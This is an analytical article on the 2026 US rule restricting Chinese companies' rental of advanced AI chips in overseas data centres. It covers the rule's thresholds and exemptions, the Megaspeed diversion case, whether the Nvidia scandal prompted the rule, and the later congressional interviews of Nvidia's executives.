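The control on renting is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS applies the control to data centres "wherever located", including those in Norway and Malaysia.

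Renting is still not an export in itself, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as if it were. The licence requirement applies to the supply of the hardware. It therefore does not seem to cover a data centre inside the United States, since delivering a chip from California to Texas is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has "materially" narrowed its 2009 position on computing services but not entirely overturned it.

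The control covers the chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips, and many never pass through the United States. American law applies to them through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends the EAR to certain products made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster notes.

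The EAR also usually exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by building the chips into a server in another country.

As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. If a server maker reads in the newspaper that its customer mainly serves Alibaba, it can't protect itself by not asking. BIS says chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

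This part of the rule depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction. A supplier that makes proper checks and is deceived probably has not broken it, even if the truth comes out later.

### The headquarters test for the customer

The headquarters test used to apply only to the company receiving the chips. Under section 744.24, suppliers also have to apply it to the data centre's customers. The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is, although Johnson describes them as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

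Nscale, a data centre company based in London, rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale will have to apply for a US licence to continue. The requirement applies because the ultimate parent is in China, even though the operator is British, the chips are in Europe, and ByteDance has a Singapore unit, Spring, that appears in Nscale's filing.

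The rule also covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it still applies if a Singaporean reseller signs the contract on the Chinese company's behalf. But the supplier needs a licence only if it knows, or should have realised, that the reseller is acting for a Chinese company.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A "significant" amount of computing power is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the measure that BIS has used for chips since October 2023:

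TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so multiplying that speed by 8 gives the same result. The EAR use these speeds rather than the ones Nvidia often advertises, which are twice as high because they assume that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip.

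| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 989 trillion | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 | About 2,250 trillion | About 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, so its threshold is also about 760 chips. This is consistent with BIS's January 2026 rule, which gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

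The threshold is low by the standards of commercial data centres. At the average price implied by Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed, about $34,000 a chip, 760 chips would cost roughly $26 million. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 chips in Megaspeed's imports, over half of them Blackwells, which are faster than H100s. Even if all had been H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 2.15 billion, or 180 times the threshold. A Chinese customer renting 0.6% of those chips would have exceeded the threshold.

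TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long someone uses them. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week goes above 12 million, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it and gets about 45 times as much computing done. A limit on total use would catch the long rental, but suppliers would find it harder to apply because they would have to predict how long each customer would stay.

### Adding data centres together

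The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer uses 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia through one such network, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence.

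If the two sites are not linked, each customer allocation is about 6.3 million, which is below the threshold. That leaves some room to stay under it by splitting up rentals. Training a large model is difficult to split between separate sites because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions with a finished model is much easier to split because different sites can handle different users.

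It is less clear how suppliers should count several Chinese customers in the same data centre. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and in another to "companies" headquartered there. If suppliers have to add the customers together, two unrelated Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each would trigger the requirement. If they can count each one separately, a data centre could serve dozens of such start-ups without a licence.

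Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of calculating the total to be key issues in industry comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

### Changes of use after delivery

A supplier might in good faith sell chips to a Malaysian operator that has only Japanese customers. A year later, the operator signs a contract with a company in Shanghai. The original sale needed no licence under section 744.24, and the chips have not moved.

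BIS can still require a licence because the EAR treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. Under the new rule, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or the data centre operator, must get a licence before Chinese customers' access exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase.

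This closes an obvious gap, since an operator could otherwise buy chips for acceptable customers and switch to Chinese customers after delivery. It also puts the duty on a company that may have no presence in the United States. BIS could cut off an operator in Malaysia from future chips, but it would find it much harder to collect a fine. Losing access to future chips may do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

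### How BIS will judge applications

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. It has not announced a presumption of denial, so the rule is a licensing requirement, not a ban on renting to Chinese companies.

Chinese companies face a stricter standard when they buy chips abroad than when they rent them. In January 2026, BIS kept a presumption of denial for sales to companies outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China. Suppose a Chinese company wants 5,000 H100s in Norway. If its Norwegian subsidiary tries to buy them, BIS will probably refuse. If the subsidiary rents them from a Norwegian operator, BIS will weigh the application on its merits. If it rents only 700, the supplier does not need a licence under section 744.24.

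BIS said the rule was meant to align protections for remote access with controls on physical shipments. The rule has brought the two closer, but renting is still the easier way for a Chinese company to get computing power abroad. There is a reasonable case for treating remote access and shipments differently, because a government can order an operator to cut off a tenant but can't easily recover chips that a Chinese company owns.

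### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app shows next. BIS reasons that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of advanced chips.

Several of the largest Chinese customers for rented computing power could benefit from this. Alibaba runs online shops, and ByteDance's main product depends on recommending videos. Both also develop large language models, and they could use the same chips for either purpose. A data centre could rent 2,000 chips to one of them for ranking products and have no simple way to tell when it started training a language model instead.

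An operator can ask its customers what they are doing and put limits in the contract. It could also monitor electricity use and network traffic, which may look different when a customer is training a large model. But confirming what a customer is doing might require access to its code and data, which few companies would willingly give.

### Licences for five countries

Separately from the control on renting, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement applies whether or not the supplier knows of Chinese customers, and it has no 12 million TPP threshold. A supplier must therefore apply for a licence even to send a Malaysian bank a few dozen advanced chips for the bank's own use.

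Suppliers do not need this licence if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. They must report these shipments every month, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

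The exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries. The American cloud company's supplier still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it knows the company will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance. A licence is also required if the company later switches its existing chips to that use.

The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion also face the threat of import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse position in the US export control system. These threats are aimed partly at the risk that smugglers will switch to a neighbouring country if the licence requirement makes it harder to bring chips through Malaysia.

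The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including D:5. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed those requirements into its worldwide system.

### Chips made for other companies

The remaining change concerns foundries, which manufacture chips for companies that design them, and the firms that package finished chips. A Chinese designer could try to have an AI chip made abroad through a company in a third country. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data centre chip if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. They can overcome this presumption in several ways, but the new rule removes some of them for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in a country that faces a licence requirement for AI chips. This change would not have affected Megaspeed, which bought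 Nvidia's chips and did not design its own.

### The 90 days for existing customers

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, because the rule refers to obtaining the licence.

Some news reports confused this deadline with the start of the rule. Inquisitr wrote that the rule "takes effect in 90 days", and Johnson wrote that companies with "pending or ongoing chip sales" had 90 days to get licences. Both are wrong, because the rule took effect on 19 November, and a supplier that shipped chips to an ordinary Malaysian buyer in December without a licence could not rely on the 90 days.

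Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a shorter grace period, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day clause. The thirtieth day is a Saturday, which is probably why AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as Monday 21 December.

Operators that continue without a licence after the February deadline will face an unusual penalty, "future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of chips, perhaps by putting them on the Entity List. BIS does not say that continuing would itself break the law.

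BIS may have chosen this wording because it has no direct authority over rentals. If an operator installed its chips in 2025 and has rented them to the same Chinese company since, it may not have exported or transferred anything after 19 November. BIS can still put heavy pressure on a company that will need new chips in a year or two, but its legal power over existing rentals seems weaker than over new ones.

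### Rentals before the rule

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of rentals to Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. If BIS treats some of those rentals as violations, they could lead to penalties unrelated to the 90 days.

A finding of that kind could put an operator, its lender and the company that repairs its servers at risk, as well as the original exporter, because the EAR forbid anyone to use, store, finance or service an item they know was supplied in violation of the regulations. That risk probably explains why BIS included its temporary assurance to bona fide operators in the guidance of 31 May 2026.

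BIS says in the introduction to the new rule that a licence was already required to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. If a Singaporean company bought 5,000 chips and rented them all to a Chinese company under a long contract, BIS could argue that the chips had been "for" the Chinese company from the start and so had needed a licence.

Operators can reasonably cite the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 and the usual reading of the rules, which allowed such rentals. BIS itself calls the November requirement "new", and giving companies 90 days to get a licence would be strange if the rentals had been illegal all along.

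For an ordinary rental, the operators' position looks stronger. It would be harder to defend if the Chinese customer chose the servers, paid for them in advance and decided where they went, because the operator might then be little more than a buyer acting for the customer. The advisory opinions would also give less protection to a company that knew its customer was working for Chinese military intelligence, which could trigger other controls.

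### Megaspeed and smuggled chips

If Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, it was already breaking the law. The new control on renting would have added little, because Section 744.24 is about who uses a data centre, and a smuggler does not need to rent out the chips.

The requirement for the five countries would have mattered more, because it covers Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, where Megaspeed operated. Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to apply for licences, and BIS could have asked where the servers were going and whether the data centres had enough space and electricity for them. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, such as inspections or regular reports.

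The rule would probably have made large-scale diversion harder. When US officials found servers still in their crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024, they could have refused further licences until the company had installed them. Under the old rules, Megaspeed could keep ordering while officials investigated.

BIS would still have depended on others for its information. An applicant can describe a real data centre and send the chips somewhere else after they arrive. Smugglers could also use countries other than the five on the new list, such as India, which was one of the routes C4ADS traced.

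A licence requirement has not stopped smuggling to China itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If that is even roughly right, the smuggling must have involved more than a few small traders, and better enforcement would probably have achieved more than another prohibition.

### Megaspeed and concealed Chinese control

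Selling restricted chips to Megaspeed without a licence was already illegal if the company counted as Chinese under the headquarters test. The new rule does not change that test, so it would not have settled whether a company that had a Singaporean owner on paper but was controlled from Hong Kong counted as Chinese.

The rule would have made appearing Singaporean less useful to Megaspeed. Under the old rules, a supplier that accepted the company's ownership records could ship without a licence, and BIS might never have heard about the sale. Now a Singaporean company also needs a licence, so someone trying to hide Chinese control would have to deceive BIS, which can consult intelligence agencies, as well as a supplier checking a company register.

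The duty to check customers is also broader than the headquarters test. Suppliers must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, so a proper check on Megaspeed would have had to consider Alice Huang even after she sold the company. If a supplier had discovered that she still helped control it, that would have been a good reason to ask BIS before shipping anything, though it would not alone have proved that Megaspeed's headquarters was in China.

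Much still depends on how well the supplier checks its customers. A distributor may see only the papers its customer provides, and it loses a sale if it asks too many questions. The exemption for American companies also gives anyone with something to hide a reason to set up a parent company in the United States. The monthly reports might expose such an arrangement, but only after the shipments have left.

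### Megaspeed and rented computing power

The rule would have made the biggest difference to Megaspeed's known business, renting chips to Alibaba. Under section 744.24, a supplier that knew about the arrangement would have needed a licence, because Alibaba's headquarters is in China and Megaspeed was many times over the size threshold. The requirement would have applied even though the contracts were with Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

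Aivres, rather than Nvidia, might have had to apply for the licence. Megaspeed's servers came from Aivres in California, and if Aivres shipped them abroad, it was the exporter. Whether it needed a licence under section 744.24 would then have depended on what it knew. Nvidia could still have been liable if it had knowingly helped Aivres break the rule. The Information's report that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang would matter much more under the new rule than under the old ones, because it suggests that Nvidia knew who would use the chips.

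If the suppliers had not known about Alibaba, the duty to get a licence could have fallen on Megaspeed when it gave Alibaba access. Megaspeed could hardly have claimed not to know its own customer. It might have argued that some of the chips were exempt because Alibaba used them to recommend products. BIS would have needed Alibaba's or Megaspeed's records to check that.

The rule gives companies a strong reason to describe an arrangement as renting. BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a licence if Apex wanted to acquire servers from Megaspeed, but would have considered the application case by case if Apex wanted to rent them. Officials therefore could not have relied on what the contracts called the arrangement.

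BIS might have approved some of the rentals. From January 2026 it was willing to consider sales of the H200 to China itself, so it could hardly have refused every rental of an H200 in Malaysia to a Chinese customer as too dangerous. Rentals of Blackwells would have been harder to justify, particularly after reports, which Alibaba called groundless, that the company had links to a laboratory with military ties.

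If Megaspeed is still providing Apex with more than 12 million TPP, it has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. It is unlikely to get one, since BIS moved to put both companies on the Entity List four days after the rule took effect. The threat of "future export restrictions" also has little force against Megaspeed, which already faces them.

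## Whether the scandal caused the rule

The scandal probably hastened the release of the remote access rule. It did not give officials the idea, and there is little sign that it changed the text.

It is hard to tell whether the scandal caused the rule, partly because people learned of the scandal at different times. The public first read about Alice Huang's alleged work for China on 29 October 2026, but senior officials had known of the suspicions since at least May, and Trump had known since October 2025. The news on 29 October can't have influenced what officials did in August, but the same facts could have influenced them before they became public.

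### How news reports connected the two events

Dille made the strongest claim in Nextgov, a trade publication on government technology, writing that the rule "marks the first policy response to the scandal". The word "response" implies that the scandal caused the rule, but Dille did not attribute the claim to any official in that sentence.

Other journalists were more careful. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes only a sequence, both in its headline and in its statement that the regulations "follow last week's shock resignation". It does claim that Huang's exit "has heightened concerns" about China renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia, but it does not say that these concerns led to the rule. The claim is also slightly odd, because his departure did not change who could rent chips. The reports about Megaspeed are a more likely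 source of the concern.

Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's opening sentence, which describes the rule as "following increased scrutiny over semiconductor exports after an alleged espionage scandal". The words "following" and "after" show only the order of events, though many readers will infer that the scandal led to the scrutiny and the scrutiny to the rule.

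NPR's account was the closest to Nextgov's. It reported that the rule came "amid the fallout at Nvidia" and that before the scandal the administration "had resisted imposing additional regulations" on foreign access to American AI, which implies that the scandal changed the policy. NPR's description of the earlier policy is accurate for 2025, when the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, but too sweeping for 2026, when BIS began asking some licence applicants about remote users and officials started drafting the remote access rule.

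The Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) called the rule the "latest step" in limiting China's use of American chips. The next paragraph reported Huang's resignation without connecting it to the rule. "Latest step" makes the policy sound steadier than it was, since the same administration had opened the way for H200 sales to China in January.

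Two outlets emphasised other circumstances. PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) said the rule "comes as questions are mounting" about how the Commerce Department allowed loopholes. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) linked the rule's date to Trump's coming meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The headline *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) again gives only the order of events, though "finalises" rightly suggests that the work had begun earlier.

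None of these passages uses Nextgov's word "response". People who had followed export controls for longer tended to see the rule as overdue. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls it "long-awaited". Morrison Foerster mentions "global attention on the risk of advanced chip diversion" and predictions of intense congressional oversight, but only as background.

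John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the closing of loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". He did not mention the scandal in his statement. He had little reason to bring up a subject that embarrassed a Republican administration, so the omission is weak evidence about the rule's origins.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS did not name Nvidia, Megaspeed or either Huang in its press release, in the rule's summary or in the opening of the rule's background section, where it explains what the rule is for. In the press release, it attributed the rule to "rapid advancement in cloud computing" and AI infrastructure, which had made it easier to use American chips from abroad. In those parts of the rule, it warned that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

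These are reasons to have such a rule, but they don't explain why BIS issued it in November 2026. The agency had already considered cloud computing in 2009, and the think tank CNAS had described the loophole in 2023.

The missing names are weak evidence against a link with the scandal. Regulations normally apply to a whole class of companies, and naming one that is under criminal investigation could complicate a prosecution. The Commerce Department also did not want to present the rule as a remedy for its own alleged inaction. BIS does sometimes refer to Nvidia in its rules. The January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), mentions the H200, but to illustrate a technical limit rather than to blame a company for a new regulation.

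### Whether the scandal gave rise to the idea

The House first passed a bill to control remote access in September 2024, long before the public had heard of Alice Huang. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the current version in 2025, told Congress that the existing controls applied only to physical exports. He said China could therefore use American technology "through the cloud", which gave it "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, ABC News reports. BIS made almost the same argument in its press release of November 2026.

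The administration was working on its own version by August, when The Information reported on the small drafting group. That was at least two months before The New York Times first reported on the alleged spy plot, so the public scandal can't have been the origin of the rule.

Officials may have started drafting the rule because of what they knew privately, and this is harder to rule out. Caputo and Curi report that the classified memo about Alice Huang reached Trump and others in May, the month of his first reported approval of action on suspected chip diversion. Marco Rubio, who reportedly drafted the memo, also runs the staff of the National Security Council, one of the two bodies that BIS said were behind the rule. Someone who read in May that a suspected Chinese agent was close to the head of Nvidia, and that her company rented chips to Alibaba, might well have decided to stop such rentals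 altogether.

So far, though, the only evidence for this is the dates and the people involved. No published account says that the memo led to the drafting group, and BIS had a more ordinary reason to start work that summer. It still had to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and after its guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, renting chips was the obvious next thing to regulate. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* called that guidance "unexpected" and said it suggested that the best American chips might have been reaching such subsidiaries, in places like Malaysia, for almost a year.

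Megaspeed's business quite likely also influenced officials as an example, regardless of the affair or the espionage allegation. Its large imports and its rentals to Alibaba were public by December 2025, and anyone drafting a rule on rented chips would have studied the company anyway.

### Whether the scandal set the timing

The first argument that the scandal triggered the rule's release is the timing. The rule had been in preparation since at least August, but BIS filed it 18 days after the first Times report and four days after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. In between, the Commerce Department needed an answer to reports that it had protected Megaspeed.

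Some evidence suggests that the rule had been stalled, as well as the proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. According to Inquisitr, Axios reported on 16 November that the Commerce Department had delayed action on the remote access loophole over the previous year, despite pressure from the Treasury and three approvals by Trump. If that is right, the rule was ready in principle and only the political will to issue it was missing. Politico, again according to Inquisitr, took the unusual statement of authorship to mean that the process had bypassed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His colleagues had failed for about a year to overcome his resistance, but they got their way within three weeks of the scandal becoming public, which is hard to attribute to chance.

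Trump's travel plans strengthen the case. BIS issued the rule on the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year during what the Associated Press called a "fragile truce on trade". An administration that wanted to protect the truce would normally have waited until he came home. It might have wanted the rule as something to bargain with, but Inquisitr reports that the White House said AI would not be on the agenda, so pressure at home is a better explanation for the date.

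Some slips in the rule's text look like signs of haste. In the version it filed on 16 November, BIS told existing operators to obtain a licence "with 90 days" of the effective date, presumably meaning "within". It also described the risk of diversion in the five named countries as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. These slips are weak evidence of haste, since long regulations often contain mistakes and several agencies may have worked on this one.

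The rule might have come out in November even without the scandal, since the first report that officials were drafting it had appeared three months earlier. Officials who had been pressing Lutnick for a year already knew, without the newspaper coverage, that Megaspeed was a problem.

The evidence of stalling is also weaker than it first appears. The three approvals that Caputo and Curi described five days before the rule probably concerned the Entity List. According to Inquisitr, the later Axios report linked the same approvals to the remote access loophole. Axios may have learned more in the meantime, or the two measures may have been confused in the retelling. Inquisitr's article is too careless to settle which, as it also gave the wrong effective date for the rule.

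Trump's remarks suggest that his cabinet was arguing about something other than the rule. On 16 November, after the rule was out, he told reporters that he understood both Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and would make a decision, Inquisitr reports. He suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The decision he mentioned was presumably about the Entity List, to which BIS moved to add Megaspeed a week later.

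BIS also did not rush the last formal steps. The rule's docket number begins with 261116, which appears to stand for 16 November, and the Federal Register published the rule three days later. The January rule's docket number begins with 260112, and that rule was also published three days later, on 15 January. If officials sped up the rule, they must have done so earlier, while settling the text or deciding whether to release it.

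Even so, the case that the scandal affected the rule's timing is stronger, and it does not depend on whether Lutnick had blocked this rule. Before 29 October the administration could leave the draft unfinished with little political risk, but after that date each week of delay gave people more reason to ask whom the administration was protecting. The midterm elections on 3 November added to the pressure because they gave Democrats control of Congress from January. NPR quotes Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, as expecting further investigations into what Trump knew.

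Any estimate of how much the scandal sped up the rule is a guess. Without it, officials might have finished the rule by the end of the year, or they might have left it unfinished for another year, as they did with the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule.

Huang's resignation, as distinct from the scandal, probably had little effect on the date of the rule. When it became public, The Information was already reporting that the Commerce Department was finalising the rule, and the Oval Office meeting on chip controls had taken place a week earlier. Headlines that say the rule came "after" the resignation are correct, but they suggest a link between the two, and the rule is more closely linked to the reports about Megaspeed.

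### Whether the scandal changed the content

No draft of the rule is public, so we cannot compare the August draft with the published rule to see what officials changed after the scandal broke. The reports from August and 12 November describe a rule on China's remote access to chips. The final text also covers shipments to five countries and the work of foundries, and Morrison Foerster notes that some of its revisions surprised the industry.

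The requirement for the five countries seems to be the part of the rule most likely to have been added late because of Megaspeed. All of them except Brazil have a known link to Megaspeed or to the companies that BIS later moved to list with it.

But officials had long worried about some of these countries. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand because of suspected smuggling to China. This was three months before the Times investigation of Megaspeed and more than a year before the espionage allegation. Malaysia also appears in smuggling cases unrelated to Megaspeed, including the shipments that C4ADS traced. BIS was already investigating Megaspeed in July 2025, so concern about the company may have contributed to the choice of countries, but the choice can be explained without the scandal.

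The duty to look for hidden Chinese owners also closely fits the Megaspeed case, but it too had a precedent in the January rule's questions about remote users. The changes for foundries surprised the industry but have no connection with Megaspeed, so the fact that a provision was a surprise does not show that the scandal caused it.

Several parts of the rule, such as the case-by-case review and the exemption for recommender systems, are milder than one might expect if angry officials had rewritten it in November. However, the August draft may have been even milder.

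The powers the rule gives Lutnick are another reason for doubt. Wang points out that Lutnick has "wide discretion" over which buyers face extra safeguards, and he needs only to consult a colleague before adding countries to the five. If his rivals wrote the text to get around him, they left him a great deal of control over how it works. They may have had little choice, because the Commerce Department administers export controls, but they could have required another department's agreement instead of only consultation.

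There is no good evidence that the scandal changed the rule, though the evidence is too thin to exclude the possibility. Dated drafts of the rule would help most. Testimony from the officials who wrote it could also show when they added the five countries and why.

### Whether it was the first policy response

Officials had already acted in other ways between 29 October and 16 November. Trump reportedly approved a crackdown in private on 5 November, but no action followed for several days. On 12 November, Attorney General Todd Blanche confirmed that the FBI was looking into the reports about Alice Huang. Singapore confirmed its own, older investigation the same week. Congressional committees were arranging to question Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler.

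These were investigations, oversight and an internal decision, none of which changed what companies were allowed to do. The Commerce and Justice departments issued their joint statement on the Megaspeed investigation late on 16 November, after the rule was out, and it described past enforcement work. If "policy" means a new legal requirement, Nextgov seems to have been right that the remote access rule was the first the US government issued after the scandal broke.

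The decision to release the rule in mid-November can be called a "response" to the scandal. The decision to write it can be called one only if the private warnings of May 2026 count as part of the scandal. If the scandal also includes the older suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips, the rule may not have been the "first" response, because BIS had been investigating the company since 2024.

The Entity List action of 23 November seems more likely than the rule to have been a response to the scandal. BIS targeted Megaspeed by name, and the Commerce Department, which had reportedly resisted that step for months, took it less than four weeks after the first Times report.

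## What Congress, the administration and others did next

After the remote access rule was announced, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the restrictions on chips were now adequate, but lawmakers in both parties wanted tougher laws and an explanation of how Megaspeed had obtained so many chips. They questioned Jensen Huang twice and Nvidia's top lawyer once in the first three days of December.

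### The House committees' requests

Three Republican House committee chairmen wrote to Jensen Huang on 4 November, six days after the first New York Times report. They were John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee. They asked about his contacts with Alice Huang and about Nvidia's safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026). The Select Committee's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) says they wanted a closed-door briefing on 18 November.

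Huang had until 11 November to accept or suggest another date. On 12 November, the day Nvidia announced his resignation, the chairmen wrote to him again. They also invited Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

Huang agreed to appear on 1 December after Republicans threatened to subpoena him, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify* (2026). However, the chairmen said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) that he and Teter had "voluntarily agreed" to be interviewed. The December interview seems to have replaced the briefing planned for 18 November.

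A fourth House committee, Energy and Commerce, became involved on 18 November. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings by 2 December, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*. He wanted to know whether Nvidia had complied with export law and how well it protected its technology.

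### Huang's interview

The House interview lasted nearly 12 hours, and Huang mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Mast said the testimony showed "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

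The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives more detail, but Mast's Republican majority chose the highlights, so it probably shows Huang at his worst. According to the committee, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. The head of such a large company might honestly not know the figures for one customer, but it is harder to understand why he had not looked them up when he had 27 days to prepare and Megaspeed was the reason for the interview.

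He gave a more damaging answer about his devices, which was that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his smartphone and computer in China at least once. They held sensitive, non-public information about Nvidia. The committee does not say that she read or copied anything.

Two days later, Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her". Both statements can be true, because someone left alone with a phone can read what its owner never meant to share. But her access to his devices makes it harder to rely on Nvidia's assurance that no secrets were compromised.

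Jensen Huang also told the House that he had been in "sporadic" contact with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. He said he did not know Kang Wei, her alleged husband. This contradicts an earlier report by The Information that the two men had met through the video game industry.

He did not recall whether he still had a security clearance, or whether he had told the government about his affairs while he held one. The committee says the terms of a clearance required him to disclose the affairs. If he did not, that failure would be separate from the complaint that he had misled Nvidia's board.

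In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He told the House he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it happened, but he would not say whether he stood by the earlier statement.

### What Nvidia's general counsel said

Huang repeatedly told the committees that Teter was responsible for export compliance and checking customers. Teter's interview the next day produced more new information about Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

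Teter said he learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, and then to Kessler, who directed him to BIS's enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

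The committee's interviewers asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility". He also believed that Huang had withheld information from him.

Teter's account partly supports the New York Times report that Nvidia intervened in BIS's investigation of Megaspeed. The Times also reported that Kessler stopped the investigation as a result, which Teter's account does not show. Asking about a customer's legal troubles is an ordinary task for a company lawyer, and by Teter's account the enforcement officials gave him no information. The request looks worse if it came from a chief executive who was hiding his relationship with the person under investigation.

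Mast has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the export controls, and the Commerce Department denies the accusation, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

Teter also said he ordered the block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, whereas the Commerce and Justice departments had said that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June. Nvidia may have paused sales in June and made the block formal in October, after the first newspaper investigation of Megaspeed. Either way, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed before it publicly defended the company that December.

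In November 2026 Nvidia blocked sales to other companies in Alice Huang's network. But Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. That would be a serious weakness, since Megaspeed had bought its chips inside servers from a server maker, not directly from Nvidia.

In May 2026, while Jensen Huang was visiting Beijing, Alice Huang asked a group of Nvidia employees for a government affairs job with the company in China, Teter said. She did not get the job.

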